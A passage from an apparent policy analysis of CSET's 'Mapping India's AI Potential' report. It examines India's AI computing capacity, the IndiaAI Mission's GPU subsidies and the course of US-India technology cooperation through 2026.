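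India spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2018, which was 2.4 percent of what the United States spent and about half of what China spent. Low spending on information technology (IT) of all kinds explains more of the gap than the early stage of cloud adoption that Chahal and colleagues described. Indian businesses spent 1.6 percent of GDP on IT, against a world average of 3 percent. If they had spent the average share of their existing IT budgets on the cloud, total cloud spending would have been about $3.3 billion. If they had instead raised their IT budgets to the world average and kept the cloud share unchanged, it would have been about $4.7 billion.

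The market grew by about 40 percent a year from 2016 to 2018, and NASSCOM expected 30 percent a year after that. The 2020 figure of $3.16 billion was below even NASSCOM's lowest forecast and implies growth of only about 12 percent a year, although it came from different sources. Chahal and colleagues expected growth to recover but calculated that spending would reach at most $5.3 billion in 2022, again below NASSCOM's lowest forecast.

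Government computers could not make up the difference. India's three machines among the world's 500 fastest ranked 62nd, 77th and 144th, and they served small research projects. The government's own cloud, MeghRaj, ran on ordinary processors, and its design did not allow graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, to be added.

### From AIRAWAT to the IndiaAI Mission

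Chahal and colleagues recommended a central AI cloud that start-ups, universities and others would share. NITI Aayog had proposed such a facility, called AIRAWAT, in its January 2020 paper on computing. A small laboratory may need hundreds of GPUs for two weeks and none for the rest of the year, so buying its own would waste most of the money. Chahal and colleagues called a central facility "pragmatic and cost-effective", but they did not compare its cost with alternatives such as subsidising rentals from private companies.

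India has mostly chosen to subsidise GPU rentals. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private providers supply the GPUs and the government lowers the price for approved users. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) put the pool at more than 38,000 GPUs, available for about 65 rupees (less than one US dollar) an hour. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government has also ordered its own AI system, which is closer to the original AIRAWAT idea.

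By August 2026 the government had approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, totalling 9.3 million GPU hours, ANI reported. A pool of 38,000 GPUs running continuously would provide that in about ten days. The average project received about 39,000 hours, enough to run 100 GPUs for 16 days. The total may leave out time set aside for the largest models, and providers may not have installed every GPU they promised. Even so, Indian researchers have received far less computing through these projects than the number of GPUs in the pool suggests.

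Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that 14 companies had won bids to supply chips from makers including Nvidia, AMD and Google, and would probably also sell capacity to customers abroad.

Sahdev argued that the mission spends too much on computing, which takes over 40 percent of its budget, and too little on data. In his view, competition will make computing cheaper without Indian subsidies, but nobody else will collect data in India's many languages. His argument about data is stronger than his argument about computing. In October 2026, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* described AI companies that had funding but struggled to get chips, memory and power. Prices may eventually fall, but that does not help a start-up that needs GPUs this year.

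Private companies plan to invest far more than the mission's 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion). Stanford HAI lists a Microsoft pledge of $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India and an Amazon pledge of more than $35 billion by 2030, which also covers logistics. Microsoft's pledge alone exceeds the $15.4 billion that Stanford HAI counted in private investment in Indian AI companies from 2013 to 2025. In February 2026, the investment firm Blackstone announced that it would lead a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian company that rents out computing power for AI (Nolan, 2026, *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit*).

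CSET's investment measure would include the Neysa deal but not Microsoft's or Amazon's spending on their own data centres, so it would leave out most of the money now promised for Indian computing. These investments are still only pledges, and foreign companies will decide who can use much of the capacity and at what price.

India's public pool of GPUs is small by world standards. Stanford HAI estimated global AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. If every GPU in the Indian pool matched an H100, the pool would be about 0.2 percent of that capacity.

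### Models trained in India

By August 2026, the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Twelve were for large models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and eight were for small language models, ANI reported. These are proposals chosen for support, so the total does not measure how many teams have finished a model or how well the models work.

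Sarvam is one of the best-funded Indian developers. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported a $300 million funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. The government was to receive a 1 to 2 percent stake in return for subsidised computing.

India is not yet among the leading developers of AI models. Stanford HAI's chart of notable models released in 2025, based on a list by the research group Epoch AI, shows 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. India does not appear, although the chart covers only selected places. Epoch AI chooses models for advances in performance, historical importance or high citation rates, so it could overlook a model useful mainly to speakers of Indian languages.

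## The case for India as a US technology partner

Chahal and colleagues ended "Mapping India's AI Potential" by arguing that India and the United States should work together on AI. The two governments have since done so, but a dispute over tariffs and Russian oil stalled their technology work in 2025. As of late November 2026, they had not signed the trade agreement meant to repair relations.

### The argument

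Chahal and colleagues began with the values that the United States and India share. They compared the two countries' national AI strategies and concluded that both governments wanted AI to be safe and reliable. As democracies, the two could offer other countries an alternative to imported censorship and surveillance technology.

"Mapping India's AI Potential" also argued that the US and Indian AI sectors already depended on each other. Indian engineers study and work in the United States, researchers in the two countries write papers together, and American investors back Indian start-ups.

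Finally, Chahal and colleagues argued that the United States could gain a stronger partner by helping India address its lack of computing power and good doctoral programmes. They argued that both countries would lose if nobody developed India's talent.

### An earlier proposal from a US commission

Five months earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent federal body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had made a similar case. Its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) proposed a "U.S.-India Strategic Tech Alliance" led by the State Department and India's foreign ministry, with working groups on joint AI research, talent exchanges, investment, patents, export controls and disinformation.

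CSET cited this proposal in its report's introduction and later reused some of the proposal's language. Both documents call the alignment between the two countries "clear" and add that "the potential to build on an already strong relationship is enormous". One of the commissioners, Jason Matheny, was also CSET's founding director. CSET's conclusion is therefore not independent support for the commission's.

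NSCAI wanted India at the centre of American policy in the Indo-Pacific and cited Chinese threats to India's territory and networks. In their proposal, Chahal and colleagues said less about security and more about universities and computing.

### What each country was to do

Chahal and colleagues suggested that the United States explore ways to give Indian innovators more computing power and to improve Indian higher education. They named no agency, budget or deadline. They also wanted India to reassure foreign investors by protecting patents better, reducing court delays, improving regulation and enforcing contracts more reliably.

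"Mapping India's AI Potential" recommends that the United States and India expand joint research. The Indo-U.S. Science and Technology Forum, which the two governments set up in 2000, had just launched a US–India AI Initiative to run workshops and help researchers meet. In surveys, Indian scientists had reported a lack of funding, Americans controls on sharing data, samples and equipment, and both groups bias for or against working with particular countries. Chahal and colleagues hoped the initiative would also address these problems.

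The two governments also disagreed about data privacy and storage. Chahal and colleagues cited American complaints about "forced localization", rules that require companies to keep data inside a country. They suggested that companies and civil society join the talks, and that the two countries later take any agreement to international forums.

### Press coverage

The press mostly repeated the case for partnership. In an April 2021 *Fortune* article, Vanian quoted Chahal's view that Americans were wrong to see India mainly as a competitor for talent. Chahal also said Indian companies tended to use American cloud providers and she had not seen them using Chinese ones such as Alibaba.

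National Defense Magazine reported that India had already "become an important strategic partner" in AI, according to an extract on CSET's website. This went further than the report, in which Chahal and colleagues called India a strategic partner in general but wrote only that in AI it had the potential to be a valuable partner and faced "serious obstacles".

### Lopsided research ties

The United States was India's largest partner in AI research by far, but India was only the eighth-largest partner of the United States. "Mapping India's AI Potential" gives these figures for 2010–19:

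| Partner of the United States | Joint AI papers |
|---|---|
| China | 38,502 |
| United Kingdom | 13,698 |
| Germany | 10,434 |
| Canada | 8,763 |
| Italy | 6,703 |
| France | 6,395 |
| Japan | 5,360 |
| India | 5,339 |

Papers with Indian co-authors made up less than 2 percent of American AI papers. India may also have depended less on American co-authors than Chahal and colleagues thought, since a year later CSET reported a much lower American share of India's foreign collaborations.

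Joint papers are a poor guide to which countries would make good strategic partners. The United States has seven times as many with China as with India. The papers show that researchers find one another useful, but they are weak evidence of whether their governments share aims.

India's existing research ties with the United States were modest from the American side, so the case for partnership has to rest on what the two countries could do together. Modest ties do not make India a poor partner, since Japan, a US treaty ally, had only 21 more joint papers with the United States than India did.

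### Who gains when Indians leave?

Chahal and colleagues called the flow of talent and information "uniquely beneficial" to both countries. The United States gains skilled workers and company founders. Indians received about 72 percent of approved H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, and most Indian graduate students intended to stay. Indian immigrants made up 11 percent of the founders of the top 50 American AI start-ups, more than immigrants from any other country.

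The evidence that India benefits is weaker, and much of it comes from Indian officials. In September 2020 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, called American support for Indian talent "a win-win for both countries". But he was arguing for favourable visa rules, and a government may accept emigration simply because it has too few laboratories and jobs.

The opposing view is that emigration deprives India of skilled workers. Indian families and taxpayers pay for an engineer's early education, and an American employer gets most of the benefit. The loss is probably worst among people with doctorates, because computer scientists who stay in the United States don't supervise students at Indian universities.

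Chahal and colleagues replied that emigrants help India from abroad. They can pass on skills, start joint research, invest in Indian companies and set up Indian branches of foreign ones, and their success may encourage others to study. Some could not have done the same work in India. Chahal and colleagues cited a 2006 study of skilled migration in general for these effects, so they had little direct evidence about AI.

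"Mapping India's AI Potential" found that American investors were far more active than Chinese ones in Indian AI, and suggested that Indian networks in Silicon Valley might be one reason. Indian researchers rarely had foreign co-authors, however, so the diaspora seems to have had less effect on research.

The two countries' interests also conflict in one respect. If the United States helped India build strong doctoral programmes, fewer Indians would need to leave, and American universities and companies would lose some of the talent they now attract. Both countries could still gain overall, but Chahal and colleagues would have needed figures on how much emigrants contribute from abroad and how many return to show this.

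### Do the two countries share strategic aims?

Commercial ties are weak evidence of shared strategy. Chahal and colleagues concluded that profit was the main driver of AI development in India and that few investments served government needs. Their comparison of national strategies is not much stronger evidence, because two countries can both commit to safe and reliable AI and still disagree deeply over foreign policy.

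The US and Indian governments share a concern about China. The opening remarks in *February 17 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, described India as a potential "counterweight" to China whose strength would help keep the Indo-Pacific open. But India has long avoided formal alliances and makes its own choices about other powers. For example, it kept buying Russian oil despite American objections.

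The United States considers more than democracy when choosing technology partners. The Tribune reported in 2020 that NSCAI had also recommended formal AI cooperation agreements with Vietnam, a one-party state. A common interest in limiting Chinese power explains that recommendation better than shared democratic values do.

### From iCET to TRUST

Under President Biden, the US and Indian governments created the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a high-level technology partnership run by their national security councils. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), an official summary of Biden's meeting with Prime Minister Narendra Modi in summer 2022 mentioned the initiative only briefly. Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group* dates its launch to 2023.

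iCET resembled the alliance that NSCAI had proposed, but this does not show that NSCAI or CSET caused it. Carnegie Endowment described it as building on at least 25 years of investment in the relationship.

AI was only one part of iCET, and most of the large projects were in other fields. General Electric agreed to make jet engines with an Indian company, and Micron pledged up to $825 million for a plant to assemble and test chips. Joint research received much less. In September 2024 the two governments announced about $15 million for 23 projects, or roughly $650,000 per project, in fields that included machine learning, semiconductors and telecommunications.

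In February 2025, President Trump and Modi renamed the initiative TRUST, short for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology". They promised a plan by the end of the year for building AI infrastructure. Carnegie India's timeline runs to February 2026 but does not list a finished plan.

### Chips, tariffs and visas in 2025

American policy in 2025 worked against several parts of CSET's argument. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 close partners but not India, even though iCET was under way. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

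Relations became much worse that summer. Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods and in August added another 25 percent over India's purchases of Russian oil, bringing the total on most goods to 50 percent. The governments also argued over Trump's claim to have brokered a truce between India and Pakistan. Kuehn (2026) wrote in *Why Technology Alliances Matter* that political work on the technology agenda "came to an abrupt halt".

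In September Trump set a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, initially for 12 months. Indians received most of these visas, so the fee mainly affected the movement of talent that Chahal and colleagues had considered so valuable. In 2021 Chahal had told Vanian there was "more hope than fears" about the Biden administration's approach to immigration.

Companies kept investing during the dispute. Google announced a $15 billion AI data centre project in India in October 2025, and Microsoft made its $17.5 billion pledge in December. The commercial ties were therefore at least as strong as Chahal and colleagues believed, but they did not prevent a serious conflict between the governments.

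### A partial recovery in 2026

On 6 February 2026, India and the United States announced a framework for an interim trade agreement. The United States would remove the extra tariffs over Russian oil and charge an 18 percent tariff on specified Indian goods, according to EconoTimes' *India-U.S. Trade Deal Nears Completion, Jaishankar Says, With No Date* (2026). India would lower its own tariffs and buy $500 billion of American goods over five years. Both sides also agreed to expand trade in GPUs.

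US Supreme Court rulings on tariffs, and the new tariffs that followed, then put the terms in doubt, The Week's *US, India on cusp of trade deal* (2026) reported in June. By early November the White House listed India among the countries with which Trump had "secured" trade agreements, although neither side had signed one, according to IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026). Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) reported that India was waiting for Washington to settle its tariffs first. India was still pursuing the agreement on 27 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026).

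Cooperation on supply chains moved faster. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where it pushed for poorer countries to have a larger say in discussions about AI. At the summit it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and other technology. The group includes two monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although Carnegie India describes it as a coalition of democracies.

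India, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration in November on protecting AI supply chains, Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported. The declaration covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

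The American case for India has shifted too. Chhabra (2026), in *Tarun Chhabra Testimony*, told the same commission on China that the partnership was also about American companies' access to a huge, growing market. Kuehn argued that India could help spread American AI to other developing countries. CSET's five measures are little help in assessing either benefit, since none covers how many Indians use AI or how much influence India has abroad.

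### The proposed AI compact

Two think tanks, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the Observer Research Foundation America, released a more detailed plan on 10 February 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *US, India should forge AI tech compact* (2026). SCSP's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* is a proposal, not an agreement between governments. Schmidt founded SCSP after NSCAI closed, and Kuehn, who helped prepare the compact, had reviewed the draft of CSET's report, so the similar recommendations come partly from the same circle of people.

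The compact gives more practical detail than CSET did. It proposes that American companies sell India refurbished GPUs that are three to five years old, which would be cheaper than new chips and still good enough for many smaller AI models. It also proposes shared certificates for AI workers, which the two countries could link to visas, and a single office in India to approve data centre projects.

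### Which recommendations did governments take up?

Governments acted on some of CSET's recommendations, but there is no evidence that they did so because of the report. Several of the ideas predated it. NSCAI had proposed joint research and closer work on patents, and NITI Aayog had proposed the shared computing facility.

| Recommendation | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Taken up through iCET and TRUST, but stalled in 2025 |
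| More joint research | Taken up, with small budgets |
| A central AI computing facility in India | Partly taken up; India mostly subsidises private GPU rentals |
| American help with computing | Partly taken up; companies have pledged data centres, and the unsigned trade agreement covers GPUs |
| American help for higher education | Little progress on AI doctorates |
| Better patent protection | Unfinished; the compact calls for clear rules on jointly developed technology |
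| Agreement on data rules | Unfinished; the compact calls for the removal of legal barriers to data sharing |

Higher education is the most important gap, because Chahal and colleagues considered the shortage of doctorates a central weakness. The largest training plan in Carnegie India's timeline is a 2023 promise by Lam Research, an American chip equipment maker, to train 60,000 Indian engineers over ten years. That training is in chipmaking and would not produce the university teachers India needs to train its own AI researchers.
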